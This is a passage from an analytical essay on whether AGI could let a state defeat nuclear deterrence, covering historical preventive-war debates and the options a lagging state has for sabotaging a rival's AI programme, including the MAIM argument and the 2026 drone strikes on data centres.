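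Many of the possible countermeasures are cheap. A defender could hang netting over long stretches of road, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster. In a crisis, it could attack the satellites tracking them, though this would be very provocative. None of this requires an AI system as good as the attacker's. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks AI may help the hider more than the finder. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" by making deception more effective. He also argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer. Fearon largely agrees, but Winter-Levy is unsure whether he would go that far. Results about computational difficulty often concern the hardest cases, and an attacker only has to solve the case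 it faces. But the defender can try to make that case hard.

### Missile defence

An attacker could also try to stop the retaliation in flight. The defence would have to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them, all within about 30 minutes. If it faced 300 warheads and had a 99% chance of stopping each one, three would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 5%. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

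AI could predict the paths of missiles, distinguish warheads from decoys and help design lighter interceptors. A rival could respond by adding decoys, which usually cost less than interceptors, or by building missiles that manoeuvre unpredictably. It could even run deceptive missile tests so that the AI learned the wrong patterns. Even a defence that stopped every missile would not stop warheads delivered in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that is supposed to travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities before a war, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

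Missile defence would be most dangerous when combined with a first strike. A defence that a full attack would overwhelm might stop the few missiles left after a nearly successful strike. If each launcher in the earlier example holds one warhead and the attacker can intercept nine out of ten of the surviving warheads, a 0.99 chance of destroying each launcher is as good as a 0.999 chance without missile defence. The attacker's chance of escaping retaliation would rise from 37% to about 90%. Neither system would have to be perfect, but both would have to work at the first attempt, and the rival would have years to see the defence being built and prepare other ways to retaliate.

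### Cyberattack on command and control

A state that could stop its rival's order to use nuclear weapons might not need to destroy them. The US system for warning of an attack and passing on orders has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken such a system, but the most uncertain. Vulnerabilities almost certainly exist, but outsiders cannot know how serious they are.

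To disarm a rival, a cyberattack would have to disable many separate networks at once without anyone noticing beforehand. The attacker would probably need long-term access, and a rival that discovered the intrusion might think a first strike was coming. The attacker could practise only on a model of the real network, and the model's accuracy would be limited by what the attacker knew about a closely guarded system. Fearon adds that disabling communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A cyberattack might therefore be more useful for delaying retaliation while other forces searched for launchers.

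A defender could disconnect more of its systems from outside networks and use several kinds of software, so that one flaw wouldn't affect everything. It could also encrypt some messages with printed tables of random codes. If the codes are truly random and nobody uses them twice, no amount of computing power can decipher the messages, though an attacker could still steal the tables or bribe the people who hold them.

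Some countries have also prepared to retaliate without an order from the capital. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which commanders open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. These arrangements make cyberattacks much less useful, but they also increase the danger of a launch by mistake.

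### New classes of weapon

Analysts can say much less about weapons that nobody has invented. AI research might produce better versions of the sensors and interceptors already described, or something different. To overturn the nuclear balance, a new weapon would have to destroy the rival's nuclear forces, block the order to use them or prevent them from reaching their targets. Otherwise, its owner would have another way to attack, but the rival could still retaliate.

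Fearon is confident in deterrence except in one case. If only one side had AGI that could reliably control the minds of particular people, that side might gain control of the officers who launch the missiles, or the leaders who command them. He is not sure what anyone could do about that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be even a "top-five problem" in such a world. Ordinary persuasion would be much less useful, because to prevent retaliation it would have to work on nearly everyone who could order or carry out a launch.

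New conventional weapons could matter a good deal in smaller disputes. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AGI well on the battlefield might seize territory that its rival values but would not risk nuclear war to keep. But he thinks better targeting would usually favour the defender, because an attacker has to move into the open to take ground. A state that lost such disputes might lose some influence even if its deterrent survived. That would be a real shift in power, but it would give a nuclear-armed state a much weaker reason to start a war than the threat of conquest would.

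### Economic growth

AGI might instead make one country so rich that its rivals could no longer resist it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead in AI into an economic, industrial and finally military advantage. Before nuclear weapons, such an advantage would have been decisive, because a larger economy could support a larger army. Fearon argues that it no longer is, citing North Korea. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet they have had little success coercing it on matters its government cares about deeply.

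Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of escalation. The poorer side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome, which is a good reason to doubt that wealth alone would let one great power conquer another.

A state with an enormous economy and automated factories could still threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent by putting sensors across the oceans, building interceptors by the thousand and aiming several warheads at every suspected launcher. Richer rivals have not overcome North Korea's deterrent so far, but its small arsenal would be among the first to become vulnerable if one of them learned to find mobile launchers. Russia's much larger and more varied forces would be harder to eliminate. A build-up of sensors, interceptors and warheads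 on this scale would also take time and be easy to see, and the rival could respond with more decoys and launchers.

### Whether the defender could keep up

The answer on every route depends on whether AI would advance too quickly for the defender to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that American leaders would have been badly tempted to strike if the United States had possessed a complete force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. In reality, progress was slow enough for each side to protect its forces, but AI that automated military research might put one country years or even decades ahead of its rival. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale's argument that a disarming strike could become practical also depends on AI-assisted research and development.

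Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that a very fast improvement in AI could change the answer, and that a slower one could create dangerous periods if governments failed to adapt. Such periods have occurred before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The US Navy became fairly good at tracking them, but it never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

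The most worrying case is probably software that suddenly gets much better at analyzing data a state already collects. Building millions of underwater sensors would alert a state's rivals, but using existing satellite images to find their mobile launchers might not. Even if the software improved overnight, the state would still need time to counter its rivals' submarines, plan an attack and persuade its leaders to trust a system that had never been used in a war.

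It is also unclear how much AI will speed up military research. Pruet and colleagues cite Microsoft's aim of compressing the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, but also a warning from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI could slow science down by making better predictions from wrong theories. Pruet and colleagues think the evidence for a substantial acceleration is getting stronger, but note that few studies have measured it. They think AI's effect on science is too uncertain for planners to assume that the old pace will continue. This uncertainty supports early investment in secure nuclear forces more clearly than it supports any estimate of when those forces will become vulnerable.

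A state that feared AI threatened its nuclear deterrent might build more warheads, use faster mobile launchers or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Each step would make a disarming strike harder, but could also increase mistrust or the chance of an accident. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a paper based on RAND workshops, warns that states so badly want to be able to find all their enemies' launchers that they might try despite the technical difficulty and the danger of alarming their rivals. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it gave no state a decisive advantage.

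### Routes that nobody can foresee

One fair objection is that a superintelligence might find a way to undermine deterrence that no human analyst has considered. Pruet and colleagues point out that the algorithms that would let quantum computers break encryption came as a surprise, as did capable generative AI. Experts listing the threats to deterrence in 1930 would have missed nuclear weapons. Nobody can therefore prove that AGI will leave deterrence intact, and estimating the risk at zero would be too confident.

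But the objection shows only that such a route is possible, not how likely it is or which side it would help. An unforeseen discovery might just as well make weapons easier to hide. Fearon calls the unlimited version of this argument "AGI Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. For every countermeasure a defender proposes, someone can imagine an AI system that defeats it. If AI's powers had no limits, Fearon argues, the only rational policy would be to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get those powers first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

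There are some loose limits on what AGI could do. It cannot break the laws of physics, and it cannot predict a commander's coin toss without information it has no way of obtaining. An unknown weapon would also face many of the same practical problems as a known one. It would have to work against almost every part of the rival's arsenal at about the same time, on its first real use, and its owner would have to be confident of that in advance. These requirements make a surprise harder to exploit, but they don't rule one out.

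*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats what a decisive advantage would look like, and what level of intelligence it would take, as open research questions, which seems right. The possibility of an unforeseen route to such an advantage is a good reason to study the problem, watch for unexpected progress and make nuclear forces harder to disable. It is a weak reason to start a war, although a frightened government might disagree. Winter-Levy observes that states know what nuclear war looks like, but nobody knows what life would be like if a rival won the race to AGI, or whether it would be so bad.

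## What have states done when a rival was about to gain a decisive weapon?

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. This is the closest historical parallel to an AGI monopoly. American leaders expected the Soviet Union to get the bomb eventually and to become much harder to coerce once it had, but they did not attack. Several governments have since considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme, and a few have done so.

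### The American monopoly, 1945–49

In *Nuclear Monopoly*, Quester asks why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The argument for preventive war, as he describes it, was that fighting with a few crude atomic bombs might avoid a later war in which both sides used hydrogen bombs. Some Americans accepted this reasoning. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. According to the historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread, but leaders were often cryptic about it because it meant striking first.

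Outside government, the best-known advocate was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament. In 1946 he argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and be willing to threaten war if it refused. He expected Stalin to give way. Newspapers reported a talk he gave at Westminster School in November 1948 as a call to attack Russia before it had the bomb, and he protested that they had misrepresented him. In the 1950s he denied having favoured preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he accepted that he had, and added that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out. Scholars still disagree about his position. Ray Perkins argues that Russell supported only a conditional threat, while Douglas Lackey thinks this reading is too lenient. In practice the distinction depends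 on how Stalin would have responded, because if he had refused, Russell's policy would have led either to war or to an admission that the threat was a bluff.

The United States tried to negotiate international control of nuclear weapons. In June 1946 its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or control every stage of nuclear production that could lead to a bomb, and would inspect all countries. Members of the Security Council would not be able to veto the punishment of violators. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and work out the controls afterwards. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take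 effect without Soviet agreement.

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and halt its own programme while the United States still had bombs and might find a reason to keep them. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, calls the offer generous in the circumstances but says it could never have convinced Moscow. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its monopoly in return for a promise it could not check. Better terms might not have helped, because in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

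When the plan failed, the United States still had its monopoly, but it was of limited use. The country had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The United States had also sent most of its wartime army home, and the Soviet army could probably have retaliated by overrunning much of Western Europe.

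In a book passage quoted in the online discussion *USA Declares Nuclear Monopoly After WWII*, Quester writes that, paradoxically, the people who most feared Soviet intentions and thought war was inevitable were also more hesitant to threaten a preventive war while the American stockpile was small. By the time the stockpile was large, the Soviet Union had the bomb too.

The United States found it easier to wait rather than attack because its intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb around 1953. The Soviet test in August 1949 was a shock. In Bas and Coe's model, a state that has the weapon has no reason to fight yet if its rival seems years from getting it, so Soviet secrecy may have helped to keep the peace.

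Moral and political objections mattered. Gentile writes of a powerful American ideal of never throwing the first blow, and the target would have been a country that was an ally until 1945. But the military obstacles also weighed against attacking, so we can't tell from this episode whether the moral objections would have been enough if the United States had been able to win quickly and with few losses.

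The years after 1949 are a harder test, because the United States was building bombs rapidly and the Soviet Union could still do little damage to American cities. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that people in and around the American government took the idea of a showdown before their advantage ran out much more seriously than historians had realised. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the government disowned his speech. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites if ordered to. Truman and Eisenhower both rejected preventive war, though Eisenhower's 1953 letter to Dulles suggests that he had seriously considered it.

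### The United States and China, 1961–64

President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s", according to one of his advisers. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to reconstruct what the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered doing about it. Officials feared that Asian countries would move closer to Beijing, that the United States would find it harder to intervene on behalf of its allies, and that India and Japan might build their own bombs.

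In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a long list of options against China's nuclear program, ranging from propaganda and blockade to sabotage, air strikes and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In their covering memo, they called the open use of force unrealistic unless the Soviet Union cooperated or at least approved. Kennedy's envoy raised the subject with Khrushchev in Moscow that July. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and predicted that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb. In September a visiting Taiwanese general, Chiang Ching-kuo, proposed a commando raid on the nuclear sites. Kennedy, who had already been humiliated by the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly that far without being shot down.

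Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the first careful civilian study of whether an attack on China's nuclear programme was worthwhile. In October 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could destroy China and China could not do the same to the United States. In April 1964 he estimated that an attack would gain "some time", perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt its programme underground behind stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's advisers recommended letting the test go ahead rather than attacking without provocation, and he agreed. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sounded out the Soviet ambassador ten days later, again without success. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

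The attack might well have failed to delay China's bomb by even four years. China's first bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that American analysts considered unfinished. They expected China to use plutonium and believed that the crucial reactor was at Baotou, where there was no such reactor. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant running. In August 1964 the CIA had satellite photographs of the test tower, but it still predicted that China would not test that year, because it calculated that China could not have enough plutonium.

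Burr and Richelson conclude that the officials who expected China to be cautious once it had nuclear weapons were far more accurate than Kennedy. The American decision not to attack looks wise in retrospect, but luck and timing played a part. Kennedy never saw Robert Johnson's 1963 study, and nobody knows whether he would have attacked if he had lived. Lyndon Johnson was campaigning for election as the candidate of peace at the time.

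### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Five years later, when China had a few nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union considered attacking the same programme. The crisis began on 2 March 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) describes how Moscow then combined offers of talks with hints that it might destroy China's nuclear facilities. Mao had intended the ambush to deter Soviet aggression, but Soviet leaders took it as evidence that China was becoming more aggressive.

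Beijing ignored the hints at first. On 18 August 1969, a KGB officer in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) reproduces the American record of the conversation. The State Department put the chance of an attack at less than fifty-fifty and called the question a curiosity. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in the margin of a memo that the Soviets would not ask such a question lightly. FAS's *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* discusses American records released later, including intelligence reports that Soviet leaders were considering a strike.

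On 27 August the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would respond to a preventive attack on China. China now took the threat seriously, and within weeks it agreed to negotiate. Gerson calls this a rare success for nuclear threats, but it nearly went badly wrong. Chinese leaders convinced themselves, on little evidence, that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By mid-October Mao had left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. The Soviet threat had given China reason to fear that the other side would strike first, and the Soviet Union would have had the same reason if it had misread the alert.

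The Soviet Union did not attack, so the crisis did not delay China's nuclear program. It is unclear whether Moscow ever meant to carry out its threat, or how much China's small arsenal affected the outcome. Gerson finds that Chinese leaders had little confidence in their nuclear weapons and relied mainly on their huge army and the prospect of a long conventional war. American analysts at the time doubted that the Soviet Union would strike, partly because a strike could not permanently remove the Chinese military threat.

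### Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria

Israel has twice bombed a reactor without warning. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes both raids in a survey of attacks since 1941. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osiraq reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors were monitoring it. Israel had fought Iraq in 1948 and 1973, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin said Saddam Hussein would have used nuclear weapons to cause another Holocaust.

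The raid stopped work at Osiraq but probably made an Iraqi bomb more likely. Research published by Harvard's Belfer Center found that Iraq had not intended to use the reactor to produce plutonium for weapons, only to gain expertise that it might use elsewhere. After the attack, Iraq began a much more determined effort to build a bomb, and by the 1991 Gulf War it was close to having one. American aircraft bombed Iraqi nuclear sites during that war, but many bombs missed, and some facilities escaped because the United States did not know they existed.

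The second raid was more successful. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al Kibar in Syria, which North Korea had helped to build and which was not yet running. Israel's prime minister had first asked President Bush to bomb it. Bush thought his air force could do it easily, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". But few governments complained. Israel did not publicly admit to the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed the site and did not rebuild the reactor before civil war broke out in 2011.

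Syria's project depended on one building and on foreign help. Iraq had money, trained scientists and other ways to make a bomb, so the loss of one reactor mattered less. This difference probably explains the results better than the quality of the bombing does.

### The strikes on Iran

In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme, which was spread across many sites. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and would be enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon, but the Israeli government argued that Iran was getting too close to one for Israel to wait. From 13 June Israel bombed nuclear sites and air defences, and killed military commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers dropped fourteen of the largest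 bunker-busting bombs in existence on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and American cruise missiles hit a site at Isfahan. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel before a ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years. The delay is hard to estimate because Iran stopped cooperating with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was. Years earlier, Fuhrmann had named six sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy to set Iran back significantly, and warned that success was much less likely than against a country with a single reactor.

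Another war with Iran followed in 2026, which suggests that the strikes of June 2025 had not removed the fears that prompted them. International law was a weak restraint. Beyond Nuclear International's *Nuclear costs of the Iran War* (2026) points out that neither the United States nor Israel nor Iran has ratified the treaty that protects civilian nuclear power stations from attack.

### Japan in 1941

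Japan's attack on the United States is a clear example of a state going to war because it expected its position to get worse, though not because of a new weapon. In 1940 Congress had approved a 70% increase in the size of the American fleet. Japanese planners estimated that their navy was about 70% as strong as the American one in late 1941, and that this would fall to about 30% by 1944. In the summer of 1941, after Japan moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze its assets and cut off its oil. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States and had reserves for two years at most. To get the embargo lifted, it would have had to give up much of what it had conquered in China.

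Japan's leaders knew that the American economy was several times larger than theirs. They hoped to seize the oil and other resources of South-East Asia, fortify the territory they took and wear the Americans down until they agreed to a settlement. In September 1941 the navy's chief of staff, Admiral Nagano, compared Japan to a patient who might die in an operation but would certainly die without one. The attack on Pearl Harbor that December gave Japan about six months of almost unopposed expansion, but by 1945 the country was in ruins.

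A weaker state may attack a stronger one if its leaders consider the alternative unbearable. Nobody was threatening to conquer Japan in 1941, but its leaders thought that losing their empire in China would be as bad as losing a war. The oil embargo was meant to restrain them, but it gave them a reason to attack before their oil ran out. A government that cuts off a rival's supply of advanced chips could create similar pressure to act soon. The main limit of the comparison is that Japan faced no nuclear retaliation. Its leaders could imagine a limited war that ended in a deal. Leaders considering an attack on the homeland of a nuclear power would find that much harder to believe.

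### What makes attacks on nuclear programmes more likely

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every instance from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested statistically what made this more likely. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the other state before, if it was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. All three make a rival's bomb look more threatening. Fuhrmann and Kreps found very little evidence that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred states.

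This finding is worrying for anyone who relies on deterrence, but it needs careful reading. According to Fuhrmann's survey, the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe, and India called off an attack on Pakistan in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. One way to reconcile these cases with the finding is that fear of a rival's bomb leads a government to consider an attack, while the expected consequences help to determine whether it goes ahead. There have also been few actual attacks, and the list of attacks that governments considered depends on which archives are open. Much of the evidence about Kennedy and China was secret until the 1990s.

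The data also include almost no attacks on nuclear-armed states. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when a state without nuclear weapons had its nuclear facilities or materials attacked, many of them during wars already under way. He finds several plans to attack nuclear-armed states but only one real attempt, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the Gulf War and missed. If the prospect of retaliation rarely deterred attackers, this may be because most of the targets could not retaliate very severely.

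### What carries over to AGI

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 is a better guide to a clash between them than the raids on Iraq and Syria. But it is only one case, and China's arsenal then was tiny compared with today's. The record as a whole modestly supports the view that nuclear-armed states do not bomb each other's strategic programmes, but it gives no reason to think they don't consider doing so.

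An AI programme would also be harder to identify. Enriching uranium to weapons grade has few civilian uses, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model might look the same from above as one that runs an online shop. Analysts knew the two routes to a nuclear bomb, and the CIA still guessed the wrong one for China. This uncertainty could discourage an attack, because the attacker would not know what to hit, but a frightened government might instead treat any large data centre as a possible target. Civilian status did not protect Osiraq, or Iran's Bushehr power station, which Iraq bombed repeatedly in the 1980s.

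States considering an attack have often looked for a partner. The United States approached the Soviet Union about China, and the Soviet Union later sounded out the United States about China and asked for its help against South Africa. Israel approached Iran about Iraq in 1977. None of these approaches led to a joint attack, and the refusals made some of the attacks less attractive. In a race between the United States and China, each would be the other's target, so neither could ask the other for support. Each would also have to judge the risks without a second opinion like the one Khrushchev gave the Americans about China.

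Kennedy's fear of a nuclear China proved exaggerated, partly because nuclear weapons are much better for deterring an invasion than for forcing others to obey. If AGI also strengthened defenders more than attackers, a state that let its rival get AGI first would probably find the result tolerable, as the United States did with China's bomb. But the comparison with China in 1964 would be falsely reassuring if AGI let its owner disarm other states.

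In most of these cases, the state that considered an attack was the stronger one, trying to stop a weaker rival from catching up. That resembles a leader protecting an AGI monopoly more than a follower trying to prevent one. The best evidence about followers is the Soviet Union's behavior between 1945 and 1949, when it faced a hostile power with a weapon it lacked. It spied, built its own bomb as fast as it could and kept a large army within reach of Western Europe. The main exception is Japan, which attacked the stronger United States in 1941, when its leaders believed that they were running out of oil and that their position would worsen if they waited.

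## Would a state that is falling behind attack its rival's AI programme?

When only the United States had the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union had no good way to stop American work on it. A state falling behind in AI would have more options. Advanced AI depends on very large data centres, the electricity they use and chips that come largely from Taiwan, and a rival could interfere with any of these. Researchers disagree about whether a rival would dare to, and whether the threat of interference would prevent a war or cause one.

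### The follower's options

Espionage is the mildest option. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. A trained AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, so a spy who copied the file would have the model. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, judged in April 2025 that China could very likely steal a leading American model. Theft could close the gap without damaging anything, but the thief would still need computing power to run and improve the model. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) notes that China has less computing power and might not keep up even with the same models.

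The follower might try to slow the leader through covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, planting hidden flaws in a model or damaging equipment. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), expects such attacks to cause little more than delays. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.) Developers measure a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Destroying the hardware would also be difficult. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached, and AI hardware is more varied and belongs to many companies. The most lasting damage might be to trust in the models. IAPS suggests that China could claim, truthfully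 or not, to have planted hidden flaws in American models, and the United States might then hesitate to use them in its armed forces.

Strikes on data centres or their power supply would do more damage, but the attacker could hardly deny responsibility. They would also be extremely dangerous against a great power, because an intercontinental missile heading for the American mainland looks much the same on radar whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional. The most extreme option IAPS considers is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which could damage electronics across the country and set AI back by years. Americans would surely regard that as a nuclear attack, whatever China said about its purpose.

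A state that was falling behind could act against Taiwan to cut off the leader's supply of new chips. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Chips already in American data centres would keep working, so a blockade would do little to stop a project that was weeks from success and would make more sense early in a long race. It could also bring the United States into a war, since American policy deliberately leaves open whether the United States would defend Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues worry less about a planned attack on the chip supply than about a crisis over Taiwan's disputed status that happens to occur during an AI race. They think the race would make such a crisis more likely to turn into war. Once the two rivals were fighting over Taiwan, attacks on data centres in the United States would seem much less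 extreme.

| Option | Likely delay to the leader | Could the follower deny it? | Risk of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage and theft | None, but the follower may catch up | Usually | Low |
| Covert sabotage | Days to months, unless the follower repeats it | Often, at least for a while | Moderate, and higher if people die |
| Strikes on data centres and power | Months to years, depending on how many sites the attacker destroys | Hardly | Very high |
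| Blockade or invasion of Taiwan | Little at first, perhaps years later on | No | Very high |

These delays are rough guesses, because no state has openly tried to stop a rival's most advanced AI work by force. The benefit of a delay also depends on how the leader responds. Suppose the follower is eight months behind, and its sabotage delays the leader by six months. The gap shrinks to two months. If the leader retaliates and delays the follower by five months, the gap grows back to seven. The follower has then gained one month and started a campaign of mutual sabotage.

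Players in tabletop exercises, who take the parts of governments, often choose sabotage. Abecassis writes for MIRI that in two such exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese players have commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both sides have continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development. He admits that the sample is small. Players also do not have to live with the consequences of a strike, so the games are probably better evidence about the limits of sabotage than about how willing governments would be to use it.

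### Attacks on data centres in the Iran war

Data centres have already become targets in one war. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged by a drone strike nearby. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) attributes this account to Amazon, which expected repairs to take a long time. Iran was retaliating against American and Israeli attacks. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones into which Amazon divides its data centres in the Emirates went offline. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that roughly 60 services were disrupted.

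Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were apparently the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The Iranian news agency Fars said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because of the role such centres play in the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American armed forces run some of their work on Amazon's computers, including an AI model for some intelligence tasks. The strikes affected banks, payment systems and delivery apps, but nobody outside has established whether they affected this military work.

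Iran's strikes show that a government at war may treat a data centre as a military target even when most of its customers are civilians, and that an attacker doesn't need especially advanced weapons to put one out of action. Winter-Levy told reporters that he expects such attacks to become more common as AI matters more, and not only in the Middle East. But Iran was not trying to stop a rival from building AGI. It was already at war, has no nuclear weapons, and hit commercial sites in neighbouring countries rather than a laboratory on American soil.

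### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, a year before the strikes in the Gulf, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers would have a strong reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project before it was complete. A state that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it would put everyone in danger. Rivals would also have the means to stop the project, from secretly interfering with training runs to physically destroying data centres. The three conclude that a government that understood this would not try for an AI monopoly, because it would expect to lose the project before it could benefit.

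They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to keep nuclear powers from attacking each other. The main trigger they have in mind is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. Hendrycks thinks this would probably take months to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice and interfere. The rival would start with small, secret attacks and move to larger, open ones only if the leader carried on. To keep these attacks from leading to war, the three authors want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what goes on inside them.

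The United States might not be the leader. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* asks how Americans might respond if Beijing pulled ahead and was close to self-improving AI. Russia might have a stronger motive for sabotage than China, because it has little hope of catching up on its own. Most of the debate, however, assumes that the United States leads and China has to decide whether to attack.

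Writing for IAPS in December 2025, Oscar Delaney restated the argument as a chain of three claims. The first is that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely, meaning that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power. Delaney gives this a probability of about 70%. The second is that China will therefore take action that delays American AI by at least six months, which he puts at about 60% if the first claim holds. The third is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war, which he puts at about 60% if the first two hold. Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole chain.

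Delaney's figures also imply a 42% chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by six months or more. This consists of a chance of about 25% that the United States backs down and 17% that it does not. The second outcome is the most likely way for MAIM to lead to war, but it need not do so, since the attacks might be cyberattacks and the United States might simply repair the damage. If China became more fearful and more determined, so that the probabilities of its expecting disempowerment and acting on it both rose to 90%, the chance that the United States backs down would rise to 49%, and the chance of a confrontation in which it doesn't would rise to 32%. Only the American response determines how the risk divides between the two outcomes. These numbers are one researcher's guesses, so the pattern deserves more weight than the percentages.

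### Would China expect to be disempowered?

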